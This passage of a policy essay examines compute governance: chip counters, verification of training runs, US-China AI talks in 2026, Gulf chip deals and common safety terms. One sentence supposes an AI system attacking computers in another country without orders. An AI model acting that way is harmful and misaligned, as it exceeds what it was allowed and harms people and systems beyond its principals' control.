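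More recent proposals go further. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop all training above a set number of operations. Chips would contain a tamper-proof counter that halts them at a limit, a global registry would record who owns each chip, and export controls and production quotas would keep chips from those who refuse to comply.

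The proposed threshold would change as developers learn to do more with less computing power. An expert panel would test each new generation of models, and if one matched the previous best performance with a quarter of the operations, the panel could cut the limit to a quarter of its previous level. This would keep the limit from becoming outdated, as a fixed one would, but states would have to trust the panel with decisions worth billions of dollars to their companies.

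The millions of AI chips already in use are a more immediate obstacle, because they have no such counters and could go on training models after new chips had limits built in. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who wanted to establish what a pause would require, acknowledge that neither the technology nor the political will is ready.

### Can anyone check a training run?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how the United States and China could check on each other if each expected the other to cheat. They concluded that verification is probably feasible even at short notice if governments allow a lot of access. Most of the technical methods need years of development, but inspectors can partly make up for their absence by visiting data centres.

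The table sets out what inspectors could do now and what they lack.

| Question | Available now | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Counting chips, installing cameras, checking sales records | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Are the chips training a large model? | Billing records, power use, interviews with staff | Chips that count their own operations; a data centre both sides trust, for re-running samples of the work |
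| Is the tested model the one in use? | Tests with the developer's cooperation | Secure hardware that can withstand attack by a foreign state |

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. Developers are learning to train one model across many sites, and inspectors may not be able to find every small site. Inspectors might have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips, because cheats could link several of them.

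Once inspectors know where the chips are, an operator can try to show that it had too little spare computing time for a forbidden run. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a site has 100,000 H100s. In 30 days at peak speed, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors confirm that 70% of the chips' time went to ordinary work, the remaining 30% is enough for only about 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, too few for a forbidden run that month.

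But a training run can last longer than a month. Over a year the same chips could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations, so inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the chips' time. For a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, like OpenAI, the figure would be 99.8%. Scher and Thiergart call this step of the argument non-trivial for most methods of checking what chips do.

Limiting the connections between chips may be easier. Operators could connect groups of 128 chips with fast links and give each group only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to send text answers to customers, but not to train a large model across groups, because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights.

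For a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is two terabytes. Sending it over a link that carries one megabyte a second would take 23 days. Compressing the data a thousandfold would cut that to about 33 minutes, but 10,000 rounds would still take more than seven months. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. Limiting the link speed would not stop a developer from improving a finished model by running it many times and collecting the results, which takes far less communication.

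In a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari found that the ones a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, but researchers measured this on cooperative users. Even at that accuracy, most flagged jobs would be false alarms if training runs were rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag about 60 jobs, of which only nine or ten would be training runs.

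Counters built into the chip would be more direct and take up little space. One design would put about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use at most about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that a related device that would sit beside existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. In April 2026, Ansari listed on-chip counting among the ideas that still had no working prototype.

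Ansari argues that seals showing when someone has opened a device would be enough, since nuclear inspectors also rely on detecting interference, and that governments should not wait for tamper-proof chips. Such seals suit a treaty because a broken one can trigger an inspection. They are less useful to an exporter trying to disable smuggled chips in a country that won't admit inspectors.

### Starting with Washington and Beijing

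A deal between the United States and China would cover the two countries with the most capable developers, and two governments can agree on details faster than fifty. Other countries could join later. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a wider group of countries, and the text was changed in negotiations before most other states signed it.

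Such a deal could also give other countries a stronger incentive to accept a safety standard. A buyer that Washington refuses can turn to Huawei, which limits what Washington can ask. If both governments sold large quantities of chips only to countries that accepted the standard, buyers would have no other large supplier. In the earlier example of the $10 billion data centre, the most a buyer would concede for access would rise from $6 billion to $10 billion.

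Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. Chip deals reduce this advantage, but less so where American companies run the data centres and American law still applies to them.

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington meeting, Trump said that he expected no moves towards AI guardrails, and that both he and China wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

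At their meeting, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments announced the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

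An incident channel could be very useful if an AI system attacked computers in the other country without orders, because the victim's government could ask whether the attack was deliberate. But the other side has to answer, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The fact sheet also left open what counts as an incident and whether either side must report one, and a channel alone does not oblige either side to prevent incidents.

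### What did Shenzhen agree?

The accounts of the 19 November meeting differ on what the leaders agreed about AI.

| Account | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, to NBC | Both sides want "at least minimum guardrails" | What "minimum" means |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to CNBC | Humans must always be involved in military decisions, and AI must not carry out major military actions on its own | How either side would check |
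| Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency | Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control | Any military pledge, guardrails or mechanism |

Trump said of the guardrails that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. The two statements are compatible if he meant guardrails that are voluntary or limited to the US and China.

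Bessent gave a more specific version, telling CNBC that competition between the countries would not affect the military pledge, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge would extend an understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

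Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents the remark on human control as Xi's proposal, not an agreement between the two leaders. The Chinese foreign ministry's account doesn't describe a specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). No joint text commits China to the pledge, and Chinese officials may have left it out because they saw it as less settled than Bessent did, or because they didn't want to publicise a limit on their armed forces.

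Even on Bessent's account, the leaders agreed on how armies should use AI, not how companies should develop it, so a developer in either country could train a dangerous model without breaking the pledge. The pledge would also be harder to verify than limits on training, because an army could change a weapon's software in minutes and an outside inspector might never see the change.

The Shenzhen talks left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Developers would find it hard to accept limits on training while their governments saw a lead as the main source of safety. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

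The choice between universal rules and bilateral deals therefore looks different for safety than for trade. Xi has called for shared international rules on AI, including at a conference in Shanghai in July, while Trump opposes global regulation. For now, China would support a broad negotiation in principle, but the United States would not. Both governments are taking part in bilateral talks, but little is under discussion.

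### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a group of countries that cooperate on technology supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore, India, the UAE and Qatar. Neither the declaration that members sign nor the group's San Francisco Declaration creates obligations under international law.

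The group has two advantages as a starting point for a safety agreement. Its members include both suppliers and buyers, and a country can join by signing a published text. But the group exists to secure supply and reduce dependence on China. Turning it into a safety body would change its purpose, and China would have little reason to join a group created partly against it.

Joining Pax Silica also doesn't guarantee access to chips, as other members could see when BIS put Singapore, an early member, on the licence list in November 2026. BIS may have had good reasons, given the Megaspeed case. To persuade governments to accept burdensome safety rules, Pax Silica would need something closer to Belfield's bargain, with published conditions and access for every country that meets them.

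### Do chip deals build inspection habits?

Supporters of bilateral deals can argue that governments get used to inspection one agreement at a time, as they did with nuclear reactors. How much a safety treaty could reuse from the present deals and rules depends on what they require.

| Instrument | Checks on chips and customers | Limits on training | Tests of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule (2025, mostly removed) | Chip counts twice a year; records open to BIS | Approved operators needed permission to train closed models above 10²⁶ operations in most countries | None |
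| UAE rule (2026) | Older limits on buyers and uses | None | None |
| Qatar deal (2026) | Physical access, remote access, customer checks | None published | None published |
| H200 rule for China (2026) | Laboratory tests of the chips | None | None |
| Remote-access rule (2026) | Suppliers must look into who rents large amounts of computing power | None, except by limiting what Chinese companies can rent | None |

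The checks on chips would help a treaty. An inspector who had counted chips in Doha for BIS could do the same work for an international agency, and the operator would already have a list of its customers. American operators will run most of Qatar's chips, and a cloud company that keeps customer records there could also keep them in Virginia at little extra cost.

But these checks show only who is using the chips. A safety inspector would also need to know what the chips are being used for, which is harder to find out, and the inspectors would have to learn how to do it from scratch.

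The bilateral deals also mostly get the wrong countries used to inspection. The United States and China have the largest developers, but no foreign inspector visits their data centres. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly extended inspection to countries without weapons, whereas a frontier AI agreement would have to start with the United States and China.

BIS could make its inspections more useful to a treaty by sharing anonymised results. Nobody has published how often chip counts fail to match, how long a visit takes, or which records operators can't produce. Negotiators would need those figures to design an inspection system for hundreds of sites. If the results stay confidential, each new partner will learn only from its own inspections.

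### Do deals use up the incentive?

Countries accept treaty obligations partly to get something they want. If the Gulf states already have the chips, a later agreement has less to offer them. The United States granted them access to the chips without any published commitment on model safety in return.

Chips wear out and become obsolete, so the incentive partly returns as buyers need replacements. Qatar will want the next generation when its allowance ends in 2028, and Washington could attach safety terms then. G42's April 2027 deadline gives BIS a similar opportunity within months. The Gulf states would probably accept modest terms, such as reporting large training runs, to avoid falling behind their neighbours.

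The threat of withholding new chips works only against a country that wants to keep up with the frontier. Suppose 10²⁷ operations are enough to train a model with some dangerous ability. If QAI's 100,000 chips are GB300s, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year at peak speed, and perhaps a third of that in practice. Refusing Qatar new chips in 2029 would not stop it from training such a model on the chips it already had. Better algorithms would also keep lowering the number of operations a developer needs. An exporter that cares about safety therefore has more to gain from conditions on the first shipment than on later ones.

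Taking back something a partner already has is also politically harder than withholding it. A government that has built a data centre and promised its companies computing power would see new conditions as a broken promise, especially if the deal mentioned only security. Washington could reduce this problem by stating in each deal that its terms will include any later international safety standard.

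Bilateral deals have hardly weakened China's incentive to join an agreement in return for chips, because that incentive was already weak. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds its own chip industry. Chinese companies want more American chips than Beijing lets in, so an offer of better chips might still interest them. Their government would more likely want limits on American developers or relief from the controls on chip-making machines, and Gulf deals don't affect either.

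So the claim holds for the Gulf states, which Washington has given much of what it had to offer, but it is much weaker for the country a treaty needs most.

### Is a rule that one state can repeal any better?

Defenders of deals can reply that a universal rule such as the short-lived Diffusion Rule would have been an equally poor basis for a binding agreement. A country that had passed safety laws to win better treatment under such a rule would not have received that treatment, even with the laws in place.

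Universal rules have contained little on safety either. The Diffusion Rule came closest with its limit on training closed models, but an approved company could have trained such a model without testing it.

The reply is right about durability, but it overlooks that other states can copy a published rule. They can't copy a licence condition that only G42 and BIS have seen. Japan or the Netherlands could put the Diffusion Rule's threshold or its security conditions into its own law, and five governments with the same text would already have most of a treaty. If one of them then repealed its version, the other four would keep theirs.

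A published rule also sets the same threshold for a company in every country. If the UAE's terms required reports above 10²⁶ operations and Saudi Arabia's above 10²⁷, a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could build in Saudi Arabia. Separate negotiations tend to produce such differences because each government bargains over its own text.

Legal obligations between states would make either approach last longer. In a treaty, the United States could promise not to change the conditions for access without notice, and its partners could promise to keep their safety laws for as long as access lasts. Neither the Diffusion Rule nor the published Gulf terms include such an exchange. The treaty would also limit Washington's freedom, and an exporter's strongest reason to accept such limits is that it wants other states to bind themselves.

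### Combining the two

Governments could combine the two approaches, negotiating investment and the number of chips country by country but using common terms for safety.

**Common minimum terms.** Congress or BIS could require every large chip deal to include the same safety conditions, much as American law sets minimum terms for nuclear cooperation. These might include notice of large training runs, protection of model weights, tests for dangerous abilities, and access for inspectors. Washington could still offer Qatar more chips than Saudi Arabia, but it couldn't give up the safety terms in exchange for more investment.

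Reporting would be the easiest condition to start with. Performing 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million hours of H100 time at peak speed. Cloud companies already total each customer's chip-hours for billing, so they could report any customer that passes 2.8 million, a tenth of the hours needed. Researchers have proposed warnings of this kind, and Ansari notes that providers could issue them without reading customers' code or data. A customer could still split a run among ten companies, but if every deal used the same reporting threshold and one office received the reports, that office could add up the customer's hours across companies.

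A most-favoured-nation clause could promise each partner the best chip access offered to any country with the same safeguards. Partners might accept strict safety terms more readily if they knew that a neighbour couldn't get better access later.

A clause that lets each partner claim any better terms given to another must not cover safety terms. Suppose Qatar agrees to report training runs and Saudi Arabia later gets chips without doing so. Under such a clause, Qatar could stop reporting too, and one weak deal would loosen all the others. The promise of equal nuclear terms to the UAE creates a similar risk, now that Saudi Arabia has a route to enriching uranium. A fixed minimum for safety requirements prevents this, because no partner can get terms below it for others to claim.

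A bilateral deal can allow other countries to join on the same conditions. The Commerce Department could publish Qatar's security and customer checks, add the safety terms, and offer the same conditions to Malaysia or Brazil. Each new member would make it harder for any one government to weaken the common terms.

If the Secretary of Commerce alone decides whether applicants qualify, they can trust the offer of open admission only as much as they trust the Secretary. A committee of the states that make chips and chip-making machines could decide instead until an international agency exists. The committee should publish its reasons, which BIS did not do for the Diffusion Rule's partner list.

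Each bilateral deal could include a clause transferring its inspections to an international body once one exists, as American nuclear inspections passed to the IAEA in the 1960s. Adding the clause now would take almost no effort and would spare negotiators dozens of amendments later. Partners would also know from the start that inspection is meant to become international, which may make them more willing to accept American visits.

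Gulf governments might ask why their data centres should open to inspectors when American ones don't. Washington could respond by inviting foreign inspectors to one or two commercial data centres in the United States, as it once did with civilian nuclear plants. These inspections would also test whether inspectors can check a frontier developer's work without exposing its secrets, which negotiators need to know before any talks with China.

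These combinations could bring in most chip buyers, which have a reason to accept the terms. They wouldn't bring in China, which can supply itself and would not sign conditions the United States wrote for its customers. The United States and China would have to negotiate a common standard as equals, and Washington could then replace the American safety terms in its deals with the shared ones. The deals should therefore allow changes to their safety terms without renegotiating the investment and chip quantities.
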